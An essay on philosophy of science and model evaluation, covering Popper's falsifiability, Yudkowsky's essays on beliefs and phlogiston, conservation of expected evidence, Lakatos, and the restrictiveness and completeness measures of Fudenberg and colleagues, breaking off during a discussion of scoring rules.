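The circle theory never becomes more probable than the ellipse theory, which it entails, but its probability has grown more than fivefold while the ellipse theory's hasn't doubled. A theory that rules out more possible observations gains proportionally more probability when its predictions hold, and this is most of what Popper wanted.

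The last row is relevant to a related dispute about simplicity. The Bayesian Harold Jeffreys held that simple laws deserve a higher initial probability, and Popper objected that a circle can't be more probable than an ellipse. Bayesians reply that the circle should be compared with an ellipse that isn't a circle. Neither hypothesis entails the other, so the simpler one may be more probable.

Popper also had trouble explaining why anyone should rely on a corroborated theory. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1981 that if corroboration only describes how a theory did in past tests, it gives no reason to trust the theory's next prediction. Popper advised people to act on the best-tested theory anyway. This advice is sensible but hard to justify without granting that surviving tests makes a theory's next prediction more likely to be right.

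### Beliefs that pay rent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) applies the demand for constraint to beliefs of every kind. It begins with two people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One says yes because the air vibrates, and the other says no because no brain hears anything. If they had left a sound recorder beside the tree, they would both expect to hear the same thing on it, so their disagreement is about the word "sound".

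Yudkowsky accepts that some legitimate beliefs are not themselves expectations of experience. He imagines someone beside a ticking clock dropping a bowling ball from a building about 120 metres tall. To predict which tick will coincide with the crash, one needs to know the height of the building and the strength of gravity, and neither belief is an expectation of any sight or sound. The law s = ½gt², which Friedman used for his falling ball, gives a fall of just under five seconds. The sound takes about another third of a second to reach the top, so the crash is heard shortly after the fifth tick.

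He contrasts this with a student whose professor teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional" (in an earlier version of the essay, "post-utopian"). The professor's evidence is that Wilkinsen's books exhibit "alienated resublimation", which is characteristic of retropositional authors. The student can repeat both statements but has no idea what to expect on any page of the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to one another. He advises asking what experience a belief prohibits, and giving up any belief that stops constraining what one expects.

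Knowing what to write in the quiz is useful to the student, but it is knowledge about the professor. Literary labels can also tell us about books. A reader who learns that a novel is a detective story expects a crime near the beginning and a solution near the end.

Yudkowsky allows that many beliefs without observable consequences may be true, but thinks we have no way to tell them from the far more numerous false ones. Some critics object that a belief could also be worth holding because it makes its holder better off.

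In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky describes failing to follow his own advice. Someone in an online chat room said that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that ambulance crews always took such patients to hospital, if only for fear of lawsuits. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, so he replied that the friend must be fine. He later learned that the friend had made up the story.

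Yudkowsky's original model ruled the story out. To accommodate it, he switched to a looser model in which medical staff do whatever the symptoms require, which would have explained a trip to hospital equally well. He concluded that a model is useful because there are things it cannot explain, however many others it can. Taken literally, this goes too far, since a model that rules out what actually happens has failed. But because the looser model fitted either outcome equally well, it gave him no reason to believe the story.

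### Phlogiston

Yudkowsky's main historical example is phlogiston, which burning things supposedly gave off. In *Fake Causality* (2007), he describes how eighteenth-century chemists used it in their explanations. They said that wood turns to ash because its phlogiston has left, that a flame in a closed container goes out because the air can't hold any more phlogiston, and that charcoal leaves little residue because it is nearly pure phlogiston. According to Yudkowsky, the chemists explained results only after seeing them, so the theory "could explain everything" but predicted nothing.

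He thinks this mistake is hard to notice because people count the same evidence twice. We see that fire is hot, infer that phlogiston is hot, and then credit phlogiston with predicting that fire is hot. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a soldier in a line sees one neighbour in front and one behind, which makes three soldiers. He asks the man behind how many he sees, hears "three", and concludes that there are six. To avoid counting anyone twice, each soldier must keep separate counts of those in front and those behind. Similarly, someone who has used an observation to arrive at a theory shouldn't count it again as a success for the theory.

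Phlogiston theory made testable predictions, so the charge that it predicted nothing is historically unfair. If a candle in a jar goes out because the air is saturated with phlogiston, a fresh candle should not burn in the same air. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley, who took the gas we call hydrogen to be phlogiston, expected that a metal's ash would absorb it and turn back into metal. He tried this with lead, and it worked. The theory also implied that things should lose weight when they burn, since phlogiston leaves them, but chemists found that metals gain weight. Some defenders then proposed that phlogiston has negative weight.

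Yudkowsky's criticism applies much better to this last move than to the original theory. Once a chemist is willing to give phlogiston whatever weight would explain the measurements, neither a gain nor a loss in weight can count against the theory. The Mises Wire article treated phlogiston as a theory whose predictions were inaccurate, and Yudkowsky treats it as one that made none. Both descriptions are partly right, because its defenders preserved the theory by giving up predictions that had failed.

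### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory sets a limit on how far anyone can treat every result as support. A hypothesis H is either true along with some piece of evidence E or true without it, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E). Rewriting each term gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H after learning E. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the rule that name. The average of the probabilities we might end up with, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each, has to equal the probability we have now.

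Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that metals release something when they burn. The chemist thinks a burnt metal is 99% likely to weigh less than before if this theory is right, and 50% likely if it is wrong. The overall chance of a loss in weight is then 94.1%. A loss would raise the chemist's confidence to about 95%, while a gain or no change would cut it to about 15%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to 90%, the chemist's original confidence. Someone who is confident of a theory can expect many small confirmations, but a failed prediction would greatly reduce that confidence.

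Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and attacked their trials in 1631. The courts he criticized took a wicked life as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. They also took both fear in prison and the absence of fear as proof.

Suppose a judge thinks an accused woman is 10% likely to be a witch and knows that 80% of the accused have led good lives. If a good life raises his estimate to 12%, a wicked life has to lower it to 2%. A good life can't raise it above 12.5%, because 80% of anything higher would exceed the 10% he started with. Few people see all the excuses together, as Spee did. Anyone who attended a single trial would have heard only one, and it might have sounded reasonable.

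The result is older than Yudkowsky's name for it, and the blog post *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites Goldstein's 1983 work. The post also shows why testing is still useful under this rule. In its example, two hypotheses start at 50% each. On average, the data raise the first hypothesis's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if the second is true. Someone who doesn't know which is true should therefore expect the probability to stay at 50% on average, but can still expect the data to move them towards the truth.

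### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as testable, meaning that we can't change its details without losing its ability to account for what it explains. He uses the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. Greeks who learned that the southern hemisphere has opposite seasons could have rejected the myth, but they could also have repaired it by supposing that Demeter's grief cools only the land around her. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, couldn't be repaired so easily. If both hemispheres had winter together, no change in the angle of the tilt would explain it.

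The claim "the bus comes at 8:12" rules out a great deal but is easy to vary. If it fails, whoever proposed it can switch to 8:40 without changing anything else they believe. An arrival time calculated from the length of the route, the bus's speed and the start of the driver's shift is much harder to adjust. Popper's criterion compares a theory with possible observations, while Deutsch's compares it with the other theories its defenders could easily have proposed instead. Each member of an easily varied family of theories may rule out almost everything even though the family as a whole rules out almost nothing, as was the case with the twenty-parameter bus model.

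Deutsch's criterion also helps people decide what to test. He imagines someone claiming that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The claim is testable, but scientists would be right not to test it, because nothing explains why grass would work or why the dose is one kilogram.

There is no agreed measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, and one may seem hard to vary only because nobody has tried. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would remove a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers ruled this out when they found that the altered law would get the moon's orbit wrong. The exponent was hard to vary because the same law had to fit many other observations.

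### Confidence, precise wording and truth

How much a statement rules out doesn't depend on how sure anyone is of it. The passenger can be almost certain that the bus will come some time today and give only a 20% chance that it will come at 8:12. Becoming more confident that it will come today doesn't help her decide when to leave the house.

Precise wording can mislead in a similar way. "The bus will come at 8:12 and seven seconds, unless something delays it or speeds it up" is precise to the second but rules out nothing a passenger could observe. A claim can also rule out a great deal without containing any numbers, as the ban on perpetual motion machines does. Precision is also useful only if the available instruments can detect it. Popper noted that an experiment can't decide between two theories if their predictions differ by less than anyone can measure. Likewise, the seven seconds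 are no use to a passenger whose watch shows only minutes.

A model can also rule out a lot and be false. The law that planets move in circles rules out more than the law that they move in ellipses, and in the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that Mars's orbit doesn't fit it. An advantage of false theories that rule out a lot is that people can discover they are false. But until then, people who act on them may do worse than people with a vague but true belief.

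### Mathematics and claims of existence

Mathematicians have proved that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, counting zero as a square. No observation could refute this. If a computer reported an exception, mathematicians would look for a fault in the program. Yudkowsky's advice might therefore seem to require discarding most of mathematics.

A theorem constrains our expectations by telling us what follows when certain conditions hold. Pebbles satisfy the rules of arithmetic, so someone with 23 of them can arrange them in four squares, of nine, nine, four and one. A builder who marks out a triangle with sides of three, four and five metres can expect a right angle. A theorem also leads us to expect that we will find a proof if we look for one, but this is a weaker answer, because a believer in astrology can equally expect to find articles about astrology.

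Popper distinguished two ways to read the axioms of geometry. If they only fix how we use words such as "straight line", no experiment can refute them. If "straight line" means the path of a light ray, they become claims about the physical world, which an experiment might refute. He was marking off empirical science, and didn't regard everything outside it as worthless. Some pure mathematics may never apply to anything, and people who value it must do so for other reasons.

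Claims that something exists are harder to accommodate because they look like ordinary claims about the world. No observation refutes "There are white ravens", since there is always somewhere else to look, so Popper classed such claims as metaphysical when they stand alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected the rival standard of verifiability partly because it would make "unicorns exist" scientific.

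One objection is that chemists predicted from the periodic table that an element with atomic number 72 existed, and this prediction was surely scientific. Popper replied that the bare claim that the element existed hadn't helped anyone find it. Searches failed until Niels Bohr worked out several of the element's properties from his theory of the atom, which, unlike the bare claim, ruled out some possible observations. Chemists then found the element, now called hafnium, in 1923.

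Bayesians have a more general reply. If finding a white raven would raise the probability that one exists, conservation of expected evidence requires that failing to find one should lower it. If we think there is a 50% chance that an island has a white raven, and a survey would find it 60% of the time if it were there, an unsuccessful survey lowers the probability to 29%. But any search covers so little of the whole universe that failing to find a white raven barely lowers the probability that one exists somewhere, so Popper's verdict is nearly right in that case.

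### Probabilities that forbid nothing

The claim that a coin is fair is compatible with any finite series of tosses. Even a thousand heads in a row could occur, so strictly the claim has no empirical content. Yet physicists test and reject claims about probabilities all the time, and Popper admitted that this seemed fatal to his theory. He answered that scientists decide to treat extremely improbable events as if they were forbidden.

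Popper still has to say which improbable events count against a hypothesis. Twenty heads in a row have a chance of one in 1,048,576, but so does every other sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin, and one of them has to happen. Scientists therefore have to choose beforehand which kinds of result will count against the hypothesis, such as too many heads or too few changes between heads and tails. They also have to choose how improbable a result must be. Popper later described setting the acceptable degree of deviation as one of the main problems of mathematical statistics.

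Bayesians compare hypotheses instead of setting a cutoff for improbability. A coin with two heads would certainly produce twenty heads in a row, so that series is 1,048,576 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. If we had initially thought that one coin in 10,000 has two heads and the rest are fair, the odds would now be about 105 to 1 that this coin has two heads. A sequence containing both heads and tails, however improbable, would rule out the two-headed coin. On this view, a probabilistic model constrains expectations by assigning some outcomes less probability than its rivals do, and the logarithmic score applies this idea to grading individual forecasts.

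The reply depends on considering the right rival explanations. If the person tossing the coin could control how it lands, and nobody had thought of this, anyone relying on the calculation would attribute the results to the coin.

### Which assumption to blame

Predicting when the bowling ball would land required the height of the building, the strength of gravity, and the assumption that nothing would catch the ball on the way down. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experiments in physics always test groups of assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs about the world. If a theory T and an assumption A together imply an observation that doesn't occur, we can deduce only that T and A aren't both true.

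Popper conceded that a determined defender can save any theory by adding an assumption, redefining a term, doubting the experimenter or doubting the theorist who derived the prediction. Examining the theory itself cannot prevent this, so he proposed a rule of conduct under which scientists decide not to rescue theories in these ways. He allowed new assumptions only if they made the whole system more testable.

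Astronomers followed this rule when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet's gravity was pulling Uranus off course. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. This proposal was just as testable, but nobody found the planet, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Popper's rule permitted both proposals, but astronomers couldn't have used it to determine in advance that Newton's theory was at fault only in the second case.

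Jon Dorling showed in 1979 how a Bayesian can divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used with it. Suppose an astronomer is 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus, and treats these as independent. The astronomer then gives a 54% chance that both are right, until observations rule that out. If the observations are equally likely under every other combination, confidence in Newton's theory falls only to 78%, while confidence that there is no unknown planet falls to 13%, so the astronomer should start looking for a planet. Someone who began with less confidence in Newton would divide the blame differently, so the method doesn't settle disputes between people who disagreed from the start.

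### Research programmes

Some ideas are useful before they rule out anything definite, because they help researchers choose which hypotheses to try. Popper himself wrote that purely metaphysical ideas had been of the greatest importance for cosmology. Phlogiston may have helped in this way. A chemist who thought that burning depended on the substances involved had reason to weigh them and collect the gases, but not to study incantations or the time of year.

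Such an idea constrains expectations only loosely and over a long time. Someone who believes that burning has a material cause should be surprised if chemists make no progress for a century and magicians do. We can also judge the idea by the hypotheses it leads people to propose. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a series of hypotheses developed around such an idea a research programme. In his account, researchers protect the programme's central ideas from refutation and change the surrounding assumptions instead. The programme is progressing if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

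Lakatos set no time limit, and Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, nobody can use the standard to decide when to give up on a theory. Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth moves around the sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers couldn't see this. His supporters said, correctly, that the stars were too far away, though this sounded like an excuse. Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838. The theory had proved useful in other ways long before that, especially through Kepler's work on the planets, but an astronomer in 1600 who wanted to discard every belief that didn't constrain what to expect would have had a fair case against it.

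## Measuring how much a model rules out

Popper could say which of two laws ruled out more when one followed from the other. Most scientists work with formulas that have free parameters, and it is hard to tell from such a formula how many different results it could have matched. Psychologists and economists have looked for ways to find out, most recently by fitting models to large amounts of artificial data.

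### What a good fit leaves out

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, complained that theories with free parameters are often believed just because they fit the data closely. A reader can't tell from the fit alone how many possible results the theory could not have fit, how firmly the data rule out those results, or how likely they were to begin with.

Suppose a theory of memory gives a formula for how people forget a list of words over time, and a psychologist adjusts its three parameters until the curve passes close to every measured point. If other settings would give rising or flat curves, the match is weak evidence for the theory. Even if the formula can only give falling curves, the measurements might be so scattered that a quite different curve would match them as well. Ruling out rising curves was also not a risky prediction, because nobody expected people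 to remember more words as time passed.

Roberts and Pashler also said that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe proposed six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted the three from other fields as good science but said that they missed the point, because it was clear what each theory ruled out and so anyone could see that the data might have contradicted it. They found flaws in the three psychological examples.

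This makes their historical claim hard to refute, because a critic's best examples will tend to be theories that could plausibly have failed, which the claim doesn't cover. Their advice doesn't depend on the history, though. They want researchers to determine what a theory rules out, check how firmly the results agree with it, and ask whether any plausible result would have contradicted it.

A common response is to report a measure of a model's complexity alongside its fit. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, objects that a strong test requires a bad fit to have been plausible, and complexity shows only that it was possible. The prediction "The bus will come between 8:00 and 8:24" rules out 935 of the day's 960 minutes, but villagers who have caught the bus for years already expected it then. Vanpaemel wants researchers to state a "data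 prior", which sets out how plausible each outcome is, before they take the results into account. If the villagers' prior gives 99% to those 25 minutes, the prediction has only a 1% chance of failing.

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued that when psychologists improve their experiments, they typically give their theories a more lenient test. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, trace this paradox to the null hypothesis, the assumption that two groups do not differ. In psychology this assumption is always false, because any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost anything. A typical psychological theory predicts only which group will score higher.

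Suppose the averages of two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a theory predicts which is higher, but the prediction was chosen by tossing a coin. With 50 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level will confirm the theory about 7% of the time. With 5,000 people in each group, it will do so about 50% of the time. Physicists don't have this problem when their theories predict a number, because more precise measurements make a false theory less likely to pass. Meehl later urged psychologists to make risky predictions too. He pointed out that a theory of climate would impress nobody by correctly predicting rain at some time in April, but would impress people if it correctly predicted which days.

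### Hits minus area

In 1991 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple score for a theory that allows some outcomes and forbids others:

score = hit rate − area.

A theory's score is its hit rate minus its area. The hit rate is the share of observations that the theory allows, and the area is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that is right 90% of the time but allows 80% of possible outcomes scores 0.10. A theory that is right 60% of the time but allows 10% of possible outcomes scores 0.50, even though it is wrong four times as often.

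The score depends heavily on which outcomes we count as possible. The village bus arrives around 8:12, with a standard deviation of three minutes, so we can work out how three predictions would score.

| Prediction | Hit rate | Score if any minute from 6:00 to 22:00 is possible | Score if only 8:00 to 8:24 is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:11 to 8:13 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 8:09 to 8:15 | 76% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
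| 8:05 to 8:19 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.39 |

When the whole day is counted as possible, all three predictions allow only a tiny share of it, and the widest one scores best because of its higher hit rate. When only 25 minutes are counted as possible, the widest prediction allows 60% of them and scores below the seven-minute prediction. Both calculations are correct, but the ranking depends on which times are counted as possible, so someone has to decide that before the score is meaningful.

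Selten's score also counts a near miss as a miss. And for many formulas with free parameters, nobody has worked out which data sets they can match exactly, so nobody can calculate the area.

### Restrictiveness and completeness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang deal with both problems in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, January 2026) by asking how closely a model can approximate made-up data. Their introductory example has two outcomes, each a number between 0 and 1, so every possible data set is a point in a square. One model allows every point where the second outcome is higher than the first, which is a triangle filling half the square. Another divides the square into a checkerboard and allows only the black squares. Selten would give both models the same area because each can match half of all data sets exactly, but only the first expresses a regularity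 that someone might care about.

We can also measure how far a random point lies from the nearest point that each model allows. For the triangle, the average distance is about 0.118, counting points inside it as zero. A baseline model that always predicts the centre of the square misses by 0.383 on average. The ratio of the two distances is about 0.31, close to the 0.30 or so that Fudenberg and colleagues got by simulation. The checkerboard scores only about 0.02, because a point on a white square is always close to a black one.

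This ratio is the model's restrictiveness:

r = (average error of the model's best fit to made-up data) / (average error of the baseline on the same data).

If the baseline is a special case of the model, r lies between 0 and 1. A model with r = 0 can match any data, and one with r = 1 does no better than the baseline on made-up data. To estimate r, a researcher first decides which data sets are eligible, usually those that satisfy a constraint the model is already known to obey. A computer then generates data sets at random, all with equal probability, and discards any that break the constraint. For each one that remains, it finds the model's best-fitting parameter values and records the model's error and the baseline's. The estimate of r is the model's average error divided by the baseline's.

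A model can be very restrictive and hopeless, so a second measure, completeness, uses real data:

κ = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − smallest achievable error).

A model with κ = 1 predicts as well as any model could from the same inputs, and one with κ = 0 predicts no better than the baseline. Researchers usually estimate the errors by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

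Scores such as AIC combine fit and flexibility into one number, but Fudenberg and colleagues measure them separately. They say one model dominates another if it is both more complete and more restrictive, and they offer no general rule for choosing when neither dominates. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests looking at what each added parameter contributes. It notes that adding a parameter always reduces restrictiveness, so the best additions increase completeness a lot relative to the restrictiveness lost.

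### Lotteries, games and villages

The main application concerns how people value lotteries. In an experiment, 179 people stated certainty equivalents for 25 two-prize lotteries, meaning the sure sums they valued as much as the lotteries. In the baseline model, people value a lottery at its average payout.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, allows people to value money and probabilities in a distorted way. In the version tested, a prize z is worth z^α, and a probability p of winning the larger prize counts as

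w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 10% chance counts as 25% and a 90% chance counts as 75%, so a person overvalues long shots and undervalues near-certainties. Raising δ to 2 increases both, to 40% and 86%. Under disappointment aversion, a rival theory with two parameters, people dislike outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. This theory can raise both weights or lower both, but it can't raise one and lower the other.

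The table gives the results for the lotteries and for two other applications.

| Setting | Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Lotteries | Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Games | Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Games | One step of reasoning, with errors | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
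| Games | Cognitive hierarchy, with errors | 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Villages | Regression on leaders' connections | 1 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Villages | Regression on eight network statistics | 8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Villages | Model of spreading gossip | 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Prospect theory scores very high on completeness, but it would have fitted fairly well almost whatever people had said. It removed about 72% of the baseline's error on made-up data sets that had to satisfy only two constraints: a lottery's value must lie between its prizes, and a better lottery must have a higher value. It did better still on people's actual answers. Disappointment aversion removed about 53% of the baseline's error on the made-up data but only 27% of the removable error on the real data, so its restrictions seem to exclude much of what people do.

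The parameters contributed very unequally. In a follow-up paper, *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) point out that for lotteries with two prizes, disappointment aversion is the same as prospect theory with γ fixed at 1. The whole difference between the two theories in the table therefore comes from letting γ vary, which raised completeness by 68 percentage points and lowered restrictiveness by 0.19. Adding δ to any version of prospect theory lowered restrictiveness a lot and raised completeness only a little. Prospect theory with γ alone did better than disappointment aversion on both measures, with one parameter instead of two.

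That is one reason counting parameters misleads. Versions of the two theories, none with more than three parameters, ranged from 0.28 to 0.92 in restrictiveness. The score for full prospect theory also rose to 0.57 on lotteries with three prizes and to 0.83 on those with six, although the theory still had three parameters.

The second application covers 466 games in which two players each choose one of three actions. In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, others respond to random players, and others respond to a mixture of less sophisticated players. Adding occasional errors to this model greatly improves its predictions. But a model with errors in which everyone takes just one step of reasoning is almost exactly as complete and restrictive, and it has one fewer parameter.

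In the third, a microfinance organization told selected leaders in 43 Indian villages about its loans, and economists recorded how many other households took them up. One model predicts take-up from how often each household would hear the news through gossip. A simple regression on how well connected the leaders were has higher restrictiveness and about four times the completeness. But with only 43 villages, the standard errors on completeness are 0.11 for the regression and 0.04 for the gossip model, so the regression's lead on that measure is less certain than it looks.

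Counting parameters works well in the village case. Made-up take-up rates for 43 villages can vary in 42 independent ways around their average, and each statistic in a regression accounts for one of them. Restrictiveness should be 1 − k/42 for k statistics, which gives 0.976 for one and 0.810 for eight, and the simulations agree almost exactly. The gossip model is about as flexible as a regression with three statistics. Completeness here is calculated on the same data used to fit the model, without cross-validation, so extra statistics raise it even if they are useless. Going from one statistic to eight raised it by 0.10, but adding seven columns of random numbers instead would have raised it by about 0.13 on average.

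### Is restriction worth having for its own sake?

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang hold that if two models predict equally well, we should prefer the one that rules out more. Their main reason is that researchers often want to use a model in settings related, but not identical, to the one they studied. A flexible model may fit well because of peculiarities in one data set. If a highly structured model fits well, we have more reason to expect its structure to hold elsewhere.

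Isaiah Andrews and co-authors tested part of this in a 2022 working paper, which also studied certainty equivalents for lotteries. Flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models within the setting that supplied the data, but Fudenberg and colleagues report that the algorithms transferred less well to new settings.

This is good evidence against extreme flexibility, but weaker evidence that more restriction is better in general, since the economic models included prospect theory, which isn't very restrictive for lotteries with two prizes. Prospect theory may have transferred well because its few restrictions are the right ones. Lucas's equation for household spending ruled out a great deal, because it made the influence of all past incomes fade at a single rate, but it still failed under a new policy.

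When data are scarce, restricting a model can also limit how badly a good fit misleads. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, connect restrictiveness to Rademacher complexity, a measure from machine learning theory. To calculate it, one labels each observation +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds how closely the model can match the labels, and averages the result over many rounds. A model that matches coin tosses well can also match accidents in real data. Rademacher complexity sets a limit on how far sample averages can differ from population averages. Ellis and Neff show that with coin-toss data and a suitable measure of error, it is essentially one minus the model's error on the made-up data. In that case, a restrictive model has a guaranteed limit on how much worse it can fit new observations from the same source, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new settings.

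Restrictiveness on its own is also easy to fake. Someone could fit prospect theory's three parameters to the experiment, fix them at those values, and present the result as a new theory with no free parameters. It would predict the experiment as well as the original does. But it would make only one prediction for each lottery, so it couldn't adapt to made-up data at all and would look very restrictive. The scores are calculated from the finished model, so they don't reflect how someone arrived at it.

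Fudenberg, Gao and You close this loophole by scoring the whole procedure that turns data into predictions, including any choice among models. Anyone who had frozen the parameters would have to refit them to each made-up data set, and so would lose the advantage. They also chose this approach because AI tools make it easy to try vast numbers of models on one data set. For each of 100 made-up rules for valuing lotteries, they gave a procedure examples, collected the prediction rule it returned, and measured that rule's error on 1,000 other lotteries.

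Two of the procedures used the same large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one it wrote a prediction program in a single attempt, without running any code, and in the other it worked as an agent that could run code for up to 20 rounds. Both were about 99% complete on the real lottery data, though the model may have seen those public data before. With 100 examples, restrictiveness was 0.33 for the single attempt and 0.025 for the agent. On made-up data the single attempt nearly always used the family of economic models to which prospect theory belongs, while the agent did so only 10% of the time. On real data both used that family every time, so the agent's flexibility didn't stop it from choosing a simple economic model when the data suited one.

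A second test, on the market shares of breakfast cereals, shows that a high score can mean little by itself. The single attempt had a restrictiveness of 0.87, far above that of any of the economists' models. But only one of its 200 programs estimated anything from the data. Of the rest, 167 used fixed or default numbers and 32 failed outright. The procedure also predicted real cereal data worse than the baseline did. A program that ignores its data will look restrictive, so Fudenberg, Gao and You treat high scores for procedures as less conclusive than low ones.

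### Choices behind the number

Restrictiveness depends on which data sets are eligible, how likely each one is, and how one measures error. The choice of eligible data sets hardly mattered for prospect theory. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang dropped the requirement that better lotteries have higher values, the average errors of the theory and the baseline both rose by about 60%, so restrictiveness rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

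The results for games are more doubtful. Eligible data sets had to meet only two weak conditions: players choose an action that is always worse than some other at most a third of the time, and an action that is always best at least a third of the time. Otherwise, play could vary at random from one game to the next. No model with one or two parameters could fit random play across 466 games, so scores of 0.97 and above are unsurprising. When the two conditions were tightened, every score was still 0.89 or higher, but the remaining choices were no more lifelike. Vanpaemel's objection applies here, since a bad fit to such data was always possible and is little evidence that a bad fit to human play was plausible.

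Ellis and Neff prove a sharper version of this. Suppose a model predicts yes or no and can't match every possible pattern of answers. If the made-up data are coin tosses, the model's ability to match them shrinks towards zero as the number of observations grows. In the limit, all such models look fully restrictive, however much they differ. Expected utility theory, a common economic model of choice under risk, would then score the same as some of its looser extensions. Drawing the made-up data from behaviour that economists consider reasonable can separate them, but the guarantee about sampling error then requires further assumptions.

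The second choice, giving every eligible data set the same probability, leaves less room for cherry-picking. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also derive this equal weighting from an axiom that how much a data set counts doesn't depend on which data set it is. Without that axiom, the analyst can weight the data sets by how plausible they seem, which comes close to Vanpaemel's data prior. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tried 100 distributions near the uniform one, and prospect theory's score stayed between 0.27 and 0.32.

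Prospect theory's score changed more, falling to 0.12, when Fudenberg, Gao and You replaced the 25 lotteries with a continuous range of them and generated made-up valuations that change smoothly from one lottery to the next. Comparisons between models were much more stable than the scores. When Fudenberg, Gao and You generated the valuations in yet another way, the ranking of fourteen models and procedures barely changed. So it would be rash to treat 28% as the amount prospect theory rules out, but fairly safe to say that it rules out less than disappointment aversion does.

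Even the ranking of models can depend on how one measures error. In the cereal test, made-up shoppers chose among 24 products, and economists' models estimated both the products' market shares and the effect of one product's price on another's sales. Mixed logit, which lets tastes differ between shoppers, came closer to the market shares than the simpler multinomial logit, with error scores of 0.14 and 0.18. The simpler model came closer on the price effects, with 0.27 against 0.42 for mixed logit. A grocer deciding how much to stock would care about the market shares, while a regulator deciding whether two cereal makers may merge would care about the price effects.

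## Scores that reward accuracy and constraint together

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang use one number for how well a model predicts and another for how much it rules out. If a model assigns probabilities, a single score can cover both, because the probabilities must total 100%. Any probability assigned to outcomes that don't happen is unavailable for the one that does, so a model that spreads its probability evenly across many outcomes can't assign much to any of them.

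Yudkowsky's essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005) illustrates this with the last two digits of a supermarket price. One theory gives a 90% chance to the ending 51. A vaguer theory spreads 90% evenly over the endings from 50 to 59, giving each 9%. Someone who knows nothing gives every ending 1%. If the price ends in 51, both theories gave 90% to something that happened, but the precise one gave the actual ending ten times as much probability. The vague theory can't give 90% to every ending in the fifties, because its probabilities would then total 900%. A theory that gives 90% to endings below 10 has only about 0.1% left for 51, so it does worse than someone who knows nothing.

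One price isn't enough reason to believe the precise theory, because it is one of a hundred theories that each allow a single ending, while only ten allow a group such as the fifties. Suppose we start with a 25% chance that the shop always uses the same ending, 25% that it stays within one group of ten, and 50% that any ending is equally likely. If we divide each 25% equally among its particular theories, "always 51" starts with a tenth of the probability of "always in the fifties". A single 51 makes the two equally probable. After a second 51, "always 51" has a probability of 89%, "always in the fifties" has 9%, and the theory that any ending is equally likely has 2%.

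### Penalties that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which we can treat as a penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and may announce any probability q. An obvious penalty is the distance between q and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The forecaster then expects a penalty of

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q,

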